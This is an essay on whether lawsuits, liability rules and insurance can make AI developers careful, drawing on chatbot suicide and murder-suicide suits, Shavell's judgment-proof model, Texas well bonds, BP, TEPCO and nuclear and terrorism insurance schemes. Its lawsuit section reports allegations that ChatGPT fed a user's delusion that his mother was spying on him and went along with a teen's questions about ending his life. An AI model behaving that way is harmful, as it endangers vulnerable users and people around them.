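Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024, arguing that it had not taken proper safety measures. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after forming a deep attachment to the app's bots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the company, its founders and Google then agreed to settle her case and four others. Google had hired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing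 deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The parties did not disclose the settlement terms, so other AI companies cannot tell what a similar death would cost them.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They argued that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI had failed to warn them of known dangers. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI denied ChatGPT had caused the death, said Raine had broken its terms of service by discussing suicide, and pointed to suicidal thoughts he had reported having years before he used the chatbot.

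Courts have not settled most of these questions, and plaintiffs are still filing suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and of collecting children's data without proper consent. These are mostly consumer-protection cases, not ordinary tort suits. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

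### Did the suits make chatbots safer?

Both companies have changed their products. In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though it relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month later. It also added parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

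Thubron writes that OpenAI made several changes "as a result of the lawsuit", but offers no evidence except that they came after it. Gulf News reports that Character.AI's ban followed the uproar over Setzer's death, but not that the lawsuit caused the ban. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California passed a law about them the next month. When a company faces a lawsuit, an inquiry, a new law and hostile press coverage all at once, outsiders can't easily tell which of them led it to act.

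The suits probably contributed. They put chat records and internal decisions before the public and prompted some of the press coverage and political attention. A more convincing test would compare the companies that parents sued with similar companies they didn't sue, or use internal documents that show why managers made each change.

Showing that the changes prevented injuries is even harder, because nobody publishes a reliable count of injuries per user before and after. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI had added new protections. His parents allege that 23 days earlier he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). One case cannot show that the safeguards fail in general, but it is a reason not to treat new features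 as proof of safety.

Customers' reactions are also hard to interpret. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt after facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems. The market may have punished the company for unsafe products, or the company may have failed because its business was weak. Teenagers have not abandoned chatbots in general. Duffy cites a Pew survey from December 2025 in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used them every day.

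### What about victims who never used the chatbot?

Some newer cases fall in the right-hand column. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate and hers sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encourages self-harm is a different question from whether it encourages harm to others. The event was a product accident for Soelberg and a third-party accident for his mother.

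Adams had no subscription to cancel, and the claims of the victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, do not depend on whether they were satisfied users of ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed the alleged shooter's account eight months before the shooting because of conversations about gun violence, but she opened another. The victims argue that OpenAI should have told the police. They also allege that its public relations officials overruled its safety team's recommendation to do so, which OpenAI denies, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

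In these cases the company can argue that someone else committed the crime. OpenAI did so over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and also argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept such arguments, tort law will give outsiders little protection in the same cases where the market gives them little.

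The shootings were terrible, but they caused smaller losses than the largest in Trout's bottom row, and they left survivors and relatives who could sue a company with enough money to pay them. The same is true of a few early accidents with autonomous agents, which the eight states also mention in their complaints.

### Which features made the precedents work?

Markets and lawsuits have improved safety mostly where harm happens often enough to learn from. Cars have enough defects and recalls for manufacturers, regulators and buyers to compare one carmaker with another. A single airline rarely has a crash, but the industry has had enough of them for investigators to find common causes. Boeing had only one 737 MAX crash to learn from before the second, which was not enough to prevent it.

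People could also trace the harm to a company. Harm from chatbots is fairly easy to trace because they leave a written record of what they told the user. It is harder to prove that the conversation caused a death, since the person may already have been ill or unhappy, which is why OpenAI emphasises Raine's earlier history in its defence in the Raine case. A cyberattack by an unidentified copy of a model might leave no such record.

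Society and Boeing could also survive the harm. The company was worth more than $200 billion before the second crash, so it could lose $20 billion and keep building planes. Its remaining managers could fix the software, and airlines could decide whether to trust them again.

Finally, many of the victims belonged to a group that could stop buying the product. Travellers who read about a crash can choose another airline, and parents can take a chatbot away from their children. These features have little to do with how old a technology is. Chatbots became widely popular only in late 2022, and within a few years their makers were facing lawsuits and changing their products. Nuclear power has existed since the 1950s, but people who live near a reactor still can't protect themselves from a meltdown by buying electricity from another supplier.

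## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay?

Boeing could absorb a $20 billion loss over the 737 MAX because it was worth ten times as much. A court can order a company to pay more than it owns, but the victims won't collect the difference. A company that knows this has less reason to prevent such a large accident than if it had to pay for all the harm.

### Why does the incentive stop at the company's assets?

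Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines someone who owns $30,000 and might cause an accident that costs other people $100,000. He would lose $30,000, the same amount he would lose if the accident cost them only $30,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect his decisions.

Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)H*, is as small as possible. But a strictly liable company with assets *A* minimises *x + p(x)* min(*A*, *H*), where min(*A*, *H*) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If the company can pay for all the harm, the two formulas are the same. If it can't, *A* replaces *H*, and any reduction in the probability of harm is worth less to the company than to society.

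Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. The table shows the expected annual costs in millions of dollars, including the cost of the precaution.

| | Cost to society | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 1,000 | 50 |
| With the precaution | 700 | 225 |

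The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, which is less than it costs, so the company declines it. The company would need more than $400 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth buying.

The company also gains nothing from limiting the damage unless it can keep the total below the $50 billion it can pay. An emergency shutdown that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would spare other people $900 billion in losses, but the company would still go bankrupt.

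Shavell points out that such a company may also take up activities that it should avoid. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can't lose more than the $100 million. Similarly, the company in the table would run its business without the precaution for a profit of $100 million a year, even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

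A negligence rule makes the problem less severe, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Taking the precaution would then save the company its whole expected loss of $50 million, instead of half of it. That is still less than the precaution's $200 million cost, but a company with just over $200 billion would take the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would need twice as much. Negligence therefore has an advantage when the harm is very large, as long as a court can tell whether the company took the precaution.

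A company like this has little reason to buy insurance either. Covering the full trillion dollars, if anyone sold such a policy, would cost at least $1 billion a year, and $950 million of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell shows that a company would never buy such a policy voluntarily if it cared only about its average returns.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) finds that a company that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little. The paper drops Shavell's assumption that spending on care doesn't reduce the money available to victims. If an accident would cost the company everything, any dollar it had not spent on care would go to the victims. A company with a 50% chance of ruin therefore gives up only 50 cents, on average, for each dollar it spends on care. As Trout notes, this effect doesn't help much with catastrophes,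 because they are so unlikely. At a 1-in-2,000 chance of ruin, the discount on a $200 million precaution is only $100,000.

### Do companies behave this way?

A rich company can avoid liability by leaving its most dangerous work to a company that has little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in jobs that make workers ill many years later, by which time a small contractor may have closed or paid out its profits. They studied how small companies entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislators changed the liability rules. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that large companies may well have been shedding dangerous work.

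This is indirect evidence, since small companies enter an industry for many reasons and their arrival doesn't show that anyone was harmed. It also conflicts somewhat with *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of American state laws that made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste. Small companies may have specialised in riskier processes under these laws, but their number did not necessarily grow. After accounting for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt strict liability, the study found that it reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases. So liability can still reduce harm overall when some companies partly escape it.

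The best evidence comes from Texas oil and gas. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to take out a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer doesn't. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to test whether producers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid such costs. A fifth of the producers had annual revenues below about $27,000, while sealing an old well so that it doesn't leak typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000.

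The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, introduced the bond requirement over twelve months from March 2002, as each producer renewed its annual licence. Because producers couldn't choose their renewal month, Boomhower could compare producers that already needed a bond with similar producers that didn't yet.

The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7%. The number of unsealed wells abandoned each month by producers going out of business fell from about 16 to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

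This is roughly what Shavell's model predicts. Small producers became more careful and produced about 5% less. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), those with the worst environmental records left the market, while large producers, which could already pay for their damage, had about as many violations as before. The result for blowouts is less certain than the others because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers.

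Companies can also escape the cost of sealing a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 and found that low-value wells tend to pass to smaller companies. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later if they had changed hands. Small operators often have lower costs and can keep a poor well producing for longer, which explains some of these sales but not why they leave so many idle wells unsealed.

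The Texas evidence shows that companies take less care when they can leave others to pay for the damage. It doesn't prove that compulsory insurance would work for AI. The damage from oil wells was small and common enough for insurers to price, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that requiring insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be careful when insurers can't observe how careful it is.

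### What happened to BP, Johns-Manville and TEPCO?

In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. American law at the time capped an offshore operator's liability for damages, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap did not cover clean-up costs or fines, and it did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules.

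BP said that it would not rely on the liability cap and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf, and it probably could not have kept the cap anyway, since a judge later found it grossly negligent. By 2018 it estimated the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, including clean-up and penalties. BP could afford to pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world. It survived after suspending its dividend and selling tens of billions of dollars of oilfields and other assets.

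The size of a spill depends on the well, so a driller with $500 million could have caused the same one, and the victims would have received less than 1% of what BP paid. Still, BP had far more to lose than a small driller, and the blowout happened anyway. The ability to pay gives a company a reason to be careful, but its managers may still misjudge the risk, as Boeing's seem to have done.

Johns-Manville, the largest American producer of asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its business was still functioning, but it faced about 16,000 lawsuits from people whom asbestos had made ill and expected tens of thousands more. It estimated that the claims would cost about $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth.

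The bankruptcy court approved a trust, funded with money and most of the company's shares, to pay the victims. The trust started paying claims in 1988 and ran short of cash within about two years. When it resumed regular payments in 1995, it paid ten cents for each dollar of a claim's value, and it later cut this to five. About a hundred other companies with asbestos liabilities went bankrupt. Some cancers caused by asbestos take 20 to 50 years to appear, so many of the managers who had exposed workers to it had retired or died before anyone sued. These managers would have had little to fear personally from the lawsuits even if they had foreseen them.

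Japan's nuclear law avoids the problem of a low cap by making a plant's operator liable for all the damage from an accident, even if the operator was not at fault. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to have ¥120 billion in financial cover for the plant. By 2023 the government estimated that compensation, decontamination and decommissioning would cost ¥23.4 trillion, nearly 200 times the required cover.

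TEPCO could not pay that. The government set up a fund to finance the compensation, and in 2012 it paid ¥1 trillion for majority control of the company. TEPCO and other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the fund over several decades, partly with money from their customers' electricity bills. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares. Some of them sued its former executives, and in 2022 a court ordered four of the executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could pay. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

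Unlimited liability therefore did not make TEPCO bear an unlimited loss. TEPCO's victims fared much better than Johns-Manville's because the state provided the money. But if a company expects a rescue like this, neither its potential victims nor its lenders have much reason to press it to be careful.

### Could AI developers pay?

Trout asks whether the leading AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose this amount because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost.

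Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay a $20 billion judgment, since each has hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and in yearly revenue. A judgment that size would plausibly have bankrupted the start-ups Mistral and Imbue in mid-2025, when Trout was writing. Mistral, a French company, had yearly revenues of about $30 million, and Imbue, an American one, had under $10 million.

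Trout is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither was profitable, and both would probably have needed more money from investors. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so they might well have paid $20 billion to keep it in business. But they might also have rushed to sell. Trout expects start-ups to end up either "very judgment-proof or not at all".

Both companies have since become much more valuable. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A company that can raise that much could probably survive a $20 billion judgment if investors were still willing to fund it after the accident.

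AI companies are already turning to their own funds, or considering it, to cover smaller claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering using some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. But OpenAI's investors provided their money to build and run AI systems, and whatever OpenAI has already spent won't be available to compensate victims.

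A trillion-dollar harm is fifty times as large as the one Trout considers. Even if OpenAI had kept all $60 billion, it could pay only 6% of the damages. It could not easily raise the rest, because new investors would be paying for harm that had already happened. Investors would have reason to put in $20 billion to save a business worth $300 billion, but not $1 trillion.

Even Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, each worth trillions of dollars on the stock market, might be unable to pay for this much harm, because victims can't collect a company's market value. Most of that value is what investors will pay for expected future profits, and a trillion-dollar accident would destroy many of those profits. Governments might forbid the company to run its models, and customers might leave. BP lost more than half its market value in the ten weeks after the blowout, when claimants were most concerned about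 whether it could pay.

Much of what remains would be hard to sell. Trout points out that the start-ups' assets consist largely of algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. A bankrupt developer's creditors could not stop its researchers from leaving either. The developer may also rent its computer chips, or owe money to lenders who have first claim on them. Victims could instead receive shares in the company, as Johns-Manville's victims did, but those shares would be worth much less than before the accident.

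A company's market value is a better guide to how much its shareholders have to lose. If a trillion-dollar judgment wiped out a company worth $3 trillion, the shareholders would lose $3 trillion, even if the victims collected only $300 billion. So a company can be unable to compensate its victims fully and still have a strong reason not to harm them.

The next table shows the most that a strictly liable company would pay each year, in millions of dollars, to reduce its chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It assumes that the owners bear the harm until they have lost their entire stake in the company. The last row shows what the reduction is worth to society.

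| Most the owners can lose | $20 billion harm | $1 trillion harm | $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $50 billion | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| $400 billion | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| $3 trillion | 10 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Value to society | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |

When the potential harm is $20 billion, every company except the smallest has as much incentive to be careful as society would want. At $1 trillion, a company whose owners have $50 billion at stake has a twentieth of that incentive, though the most valuable companies could still have all of it. At $10 trillion, even the most valuable companies have less than a third. Owners can't lose more than their company is worth, so the gap keeps growing with the harm, up to losses that would leave nobody to collect damages.

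Pessimists are right that no AI developer could pay for the largest catastrophes, but the richest developers could pay for the kind of accident an insurer might cover. For harms in between, whether they can pay depends on whether "pay" means compensating the victims or having enough at stake to be careful.

Trout thinks other problems matter more than limited assets. The standard model counts only the money a company has now, leaving out future profits and things its leaders value for non-financial reasons. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That seems right, but it isn't entirely reassuring. Founders who care about their companies for more than the money have an extra reason to avoid bankruptcy. But Trout also argues that these founders believe whoever wins the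 race to build human-level AI will decide humanity's future, and someone who believes this may fear losing the race more than losing the company.

### What about smaller developers and open-weight models?

A small developer has less to lose than a large one but could be just as dangerous. At present only a few rich companies can afford to train the most capable models. But if Ball is right that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, a model that costs $1 billion to build today could cost $10 million in two years, and companies with very few assets could then build it. The richest developers might still have the most capable models, but the cheaper ones could also be dangerous.

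Large developers could also shed dangerous work, as Ringleb and Wiggins suspected some manufacturers of doing. A developer might put a risky product into a subsidiary with little money, or license the model to a start-up that sells it for dangerous uses. The courts would decide whether this protected the developer. In the Character.AI cases, Google joined the settlement even though the start-up ran the chatbot. If the families could have recovered only from Character.AI, their compensation would have depended on what a start-up could pay.

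Publishers of open-weight models range from Meta, which could pay very large damages, to university groups and individuals, who could not. They can't recall a model once other people have downloaded it. If someone modifies the model and causes a catastrophe with it, the victims would have to persuade a court that the publisher was responsible before they could collect from it. If the court blamed only the person who modified it, the victims could seek damages only from that person, who might be a student with little money.

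A small publisher may also have closed by the time the harm occurs, like the Texas producers that went out of business and left unsealed wells behind. Texas could require producers to post a bond in advance because they needed a licence to operate, and it could refuse to renew the licence of any that didn't. But people can generally publish a model's weights on a website without a licence.

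## What makes a loss uninsurable, and how were nuclear power and terrorism covered?

Insurers could price the damage from Texas oil wells, but for some larger losses no insurer will sell enough cover at a price buyers would pay. Insurers have refused to cover the worst losses from nuclear power, terrorism and cyberattacks, and their reasons help show how much of the difficulty of insuring AI comes from its newness.

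### When can an insurer cover a loss?

Insurance works best when the insurer can sell many similar policies whose losses happen independently, estimate how likely a loss is, know the most it might have to pay, and keep customers from becoming careless (moral hazard). House fires meet these conditions fairly well, because a kitchen fire rarely spreads across a city and insurers have long records of past fires. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that climate change losses fit much less well and still exceed what insurance markets can absorb.

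Independence matters because it makes an insurer's total losses more predictable. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $100 million claim. In an average year, ten customers claim and the insurer pays $1 billion. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year's total is from the average, is about $315 million. An insurer with $2.1 billion could then pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000.

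Now suppose all 1,000 customers depend on the same software, and a flaw in it would make them all claim at once. Claims still average $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion about once a century, so it needs $100 billion available at all times. If it collects $1 billion in premiums towards this and investors want 5% a year for putting the other $99 billion at risk, their return adds almost $5 million to the annual price of each policy. A customer with an expected loss of $1 million a year would have to pay about $6 million, and most would rather go uninsured.

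Even a weak link between the losses does a lot of damage. For *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a claim of size *L*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation is

*L* × √( *n p* (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ).

The table gives the standard deviation as a share of the average yearly cost.

| Number of policies | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
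| 1,000 | 31% | 104% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 99% |

When losses are independent, an insurer can make its costs predictable by selling more policies. With a correlation of only 0.01 between losses, selling a hundred times as many policies barely helps.

When several insurers compete to cover a loss whose probability is unknown, the one that offers the lowest price is often the one that underestimated the risk most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers protect themselves by charging extra when they are unsure of the risk.

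An insurer can always limit its payout by writing a maximum into the policy, so it can sell $10 million of cover against a trillion-dollar accident without much risk to itself. A loss is therefore seldom entirely uninsurable. Insurers will usually cover it up to some limit, and the dispute is about who pays for the rest.

### Why wouldn't insurers fully cover the first nuclear plants?

A 1954 law allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in the United States, and those companies soon asked insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. In the 1959 actuarial paper *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, Butler recalls that a $10 million policy was a major undertaking at the time. He guesses that all the world's insurers together would have covered no more than $20 million for any one risk.

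Insurers had no reliable estimate of how likely a nuclear accident was. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of what might happen if a large reactor failed. Some experts refused to give a probability. Others put the yearly chance of a serious accident at a large reactor somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For a $60 million policy, that range implies an expected loss of between $600 and six cents a year. Estimates for a complete meltdown ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage and from zero to 3,400 deaths.

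There were also very few reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the American nuclear regulator, lists the small number of risks and the small premiums as obstacles for insurers, along with the possible size of a loss and the difficulty of predicting it. In 1959 the larger of two groups of insurers expected to collect a little over $500,000 in premiums. It had promised to pay up to $46.5 million for a single accident, or about ninety years of premiums at that rate.

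The insurers responded by sharing the risk in two groups. By 1959, the groups had 141 and 105 member companies and together offered $60 million of coverage for each reactor. The insurers also stopped covering nuclear accidents in their ordinary policies. Otherwise, one meltdown could have led to claims on thousands of home, factory and car policies, and the same insurer might have paid several times over. Butler explains that this exclusion reassured foreign reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), which then supplied about 30% of the groups' capacity. American property and liability policies still exclude nuclear accidents.

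Sixty million dollars was an unprecedented sum for one risk, but it was less than 1% of the worst estimate. The head of one New York utility said he would build his reactor but would not load any fuel until someone had solved the insurance problem. Others said they would not even start building.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The government promised up to $500 million on top of private insurance, and the law cancelled any liability above the total of $560 million. A congressional staff director had suggested the $500 million without any calculation, because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted no limit on the government's promise, since nobody had a sound basis for choosing one.

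### Who would pay for a nuclear accident now?

In 1975 Congress began shifting the government's share of accident costs to the industry. Each reactor owner had to promise to pay up to $5 million if an accident happened at any reactor. As more plants opened, these promises replaced the federal money, and by November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence, the owners and their insurers could cover the full $560 million limit. That limit has since risen. The table shows the current arrangement for large reactors, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

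| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to another 5% | About $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, so they do not need to buy a $15 billion policy, which no insurer would sell. But victims might have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate the second layer would take more than six years to pay out in full.

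Victims of a severe radioactive release do not have to prove that anyone was careless, because reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences. The first layer of insurance costs the owners little, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Before expenses, premiums at that rate would cover one full $500 million loss about every 450 years.

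The federal government still covers some of the liability for small reactors. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, below the 100-megawatt threshold for the second layer. Under the current rules, its owner would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

The largest test of the Act came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid living expenses for families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a suit by local residents over their economic losses. The litigation ended in 2003. In all, the insurers paid about $71 million, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses.

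The scheme worked well for that accident, but little radiation escaped and the bill was only about half of the private cover available. No American accident has ever reached the second layer. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima accident has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. It calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

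### Is the limit on liability a subsidy?

Critics of the Act say its liability limit lets nuclear companies avoid part of the cost of the worst accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters answer that the scheme guarantees victims a source of money and has cost taxpayers very little. Both claims can be true, because the limit can be worth a lot to a company even if it has not yet been needed.

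The limit's value to a reactor owner depends on the probability of a major accident, which nobody knows. If an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of damage to outsiders, about $84 billion would be above the limit. If such an accident has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, the limit spares the owner an expected cost of $8.4 million a year, several times its insurance premium. If the chance is 1 in a million, the limit is worth $84,000 a year. These figures also assume that the owner could have paid the full damages and that Congress would not make the industry pay more.

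In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the limit makes companies careless. People living near two planned plants had sued, and a lower court had agreed with them that the Act tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government still reviewed each plant's safety before licensing it, and because the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident.

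The accident at Three Mile Island supported the Court's second reason a year later. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. An owner who expected an accident like that would have had a strong reason to prevent it, whatever its legal liability. The argument is weaker for an accident like Fukushima, where outsiders lost far more than any reactor is worth. The Court's first reason amounts to an argument that regulation can make up for weak liability, so it doesn't show that liability helped prevent accidents.

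Trout defends the liability limit on the grounds that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. A legal limit well above what the company owns, together with compulsory insurance, gives victims more than they could have collected otherwise. This is a good argument about compensation, but it is less convincing about care, because Price-Anderson spreads the bill across reactor owners. An owner with one reactor that caused $16 billion of damage would itself pay about $166 million, or 1% of the total, and a careful owner elsewhere would pay the same for its own reactor. A utility worth $10 billion would have far more to lose under ordinary liability.

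### Why did insurers stop covering terrorism?

Before 11 September 2001, most American commercial policies covered terrorism without a separate charge, because insurers saw it as one more cause of fires and explosions. The attacks that day cost insurers more than $30 billion. The same event produced claims for buildings, aircraft, lost business, injured workers and life insurance, which insurers had treated as largely separate risks.

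Reinsurers responded by excluding terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal. Ordinary insurers could not safely keep the whole risk, and most states let them exclude it too. Lenders often require property owners to insure against terrorism, so some sales and building projects ran into trouble.

Insurers could not get a reliable probability of terrorism from past attacks, because terrorists respond to defenses. If they see guards at one building, they can attack another, whereas a storm does not react to a flood wall. Governments also hold the best information about terrorists' plans and keep it secret.

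In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a government backstop (a promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers cover). Insurers must offer their commercial customers terrorism cover, though customers may decline it. In return, the government shares the cost of any attack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, once insured losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government owes nothing more, and nor does any insurer that has paid its share. Congress last renewed the programme in 2019, extending it to the end of 2027.

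An insurer that collected $10 billion in premiums and faced $12 billion in claims would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion. Its total would be $4 billion, and the government would pay the other $8 billion. The government charges nothing in advance for this promise, but if the insurance industry's own share of the losses was small, it must later recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders. The programme paid out nothing in its first two decades because the Treasury never certified an attack.

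Britain had faced the same problem earlier, when reinsurers withdrew after an IRA bomb in the City of London in 1992. The next year, insurers and the government set up a shared reinsurer called Pool Re. Unlike American insurers, Pool Re pays the government for its guarantee.

Terrorism insurance mostly covers the victims of attacks. An office landlord can hire guards but has little influence over whether terrorists exist, so a cheap government guarantee does not make attacks much more likely. A nuclear operator controls much of the danger its insurance covers, and so would an AI developer. A government backstop for either could therefore harm safety more than the terrorism programme does. Tran also asks why taxpayers should financially back a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good.

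### How did cyberattacks become partly insurable?

The American insurer AIG sold what is usually regarded as the first cyber policy in 1997. Insurers then knew little about how often hackers would break into a company or how much a break-in would cost. A California law that took effect in 2003 required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and other states copied it. Notifying people was a predictable expense that companies could insure, and the notices gave insurers a record of thefts. By 2024 companies around the world were spending about $15 billion a year on cyber insurance.

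Around 2020, ransomware attacks became much more successful, and claims on cyber insurance rose sharply. Insurers raised their prices, reduced the amounts they would cover and required precautions such as offline backups and two-factor authentication. Prices later fell again. This is roughly how an insurance market should respond to a new danger, but the response came more than twenty years after the first cyber policies.

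Insurers have been much less willing to cover an attack that hits many policyholders at once. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies across the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion did not clearly apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting. Merck settled with the remaining insurers before the state's supreme court heard the case.

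Insurers then changed their policy wording. From March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet itself.

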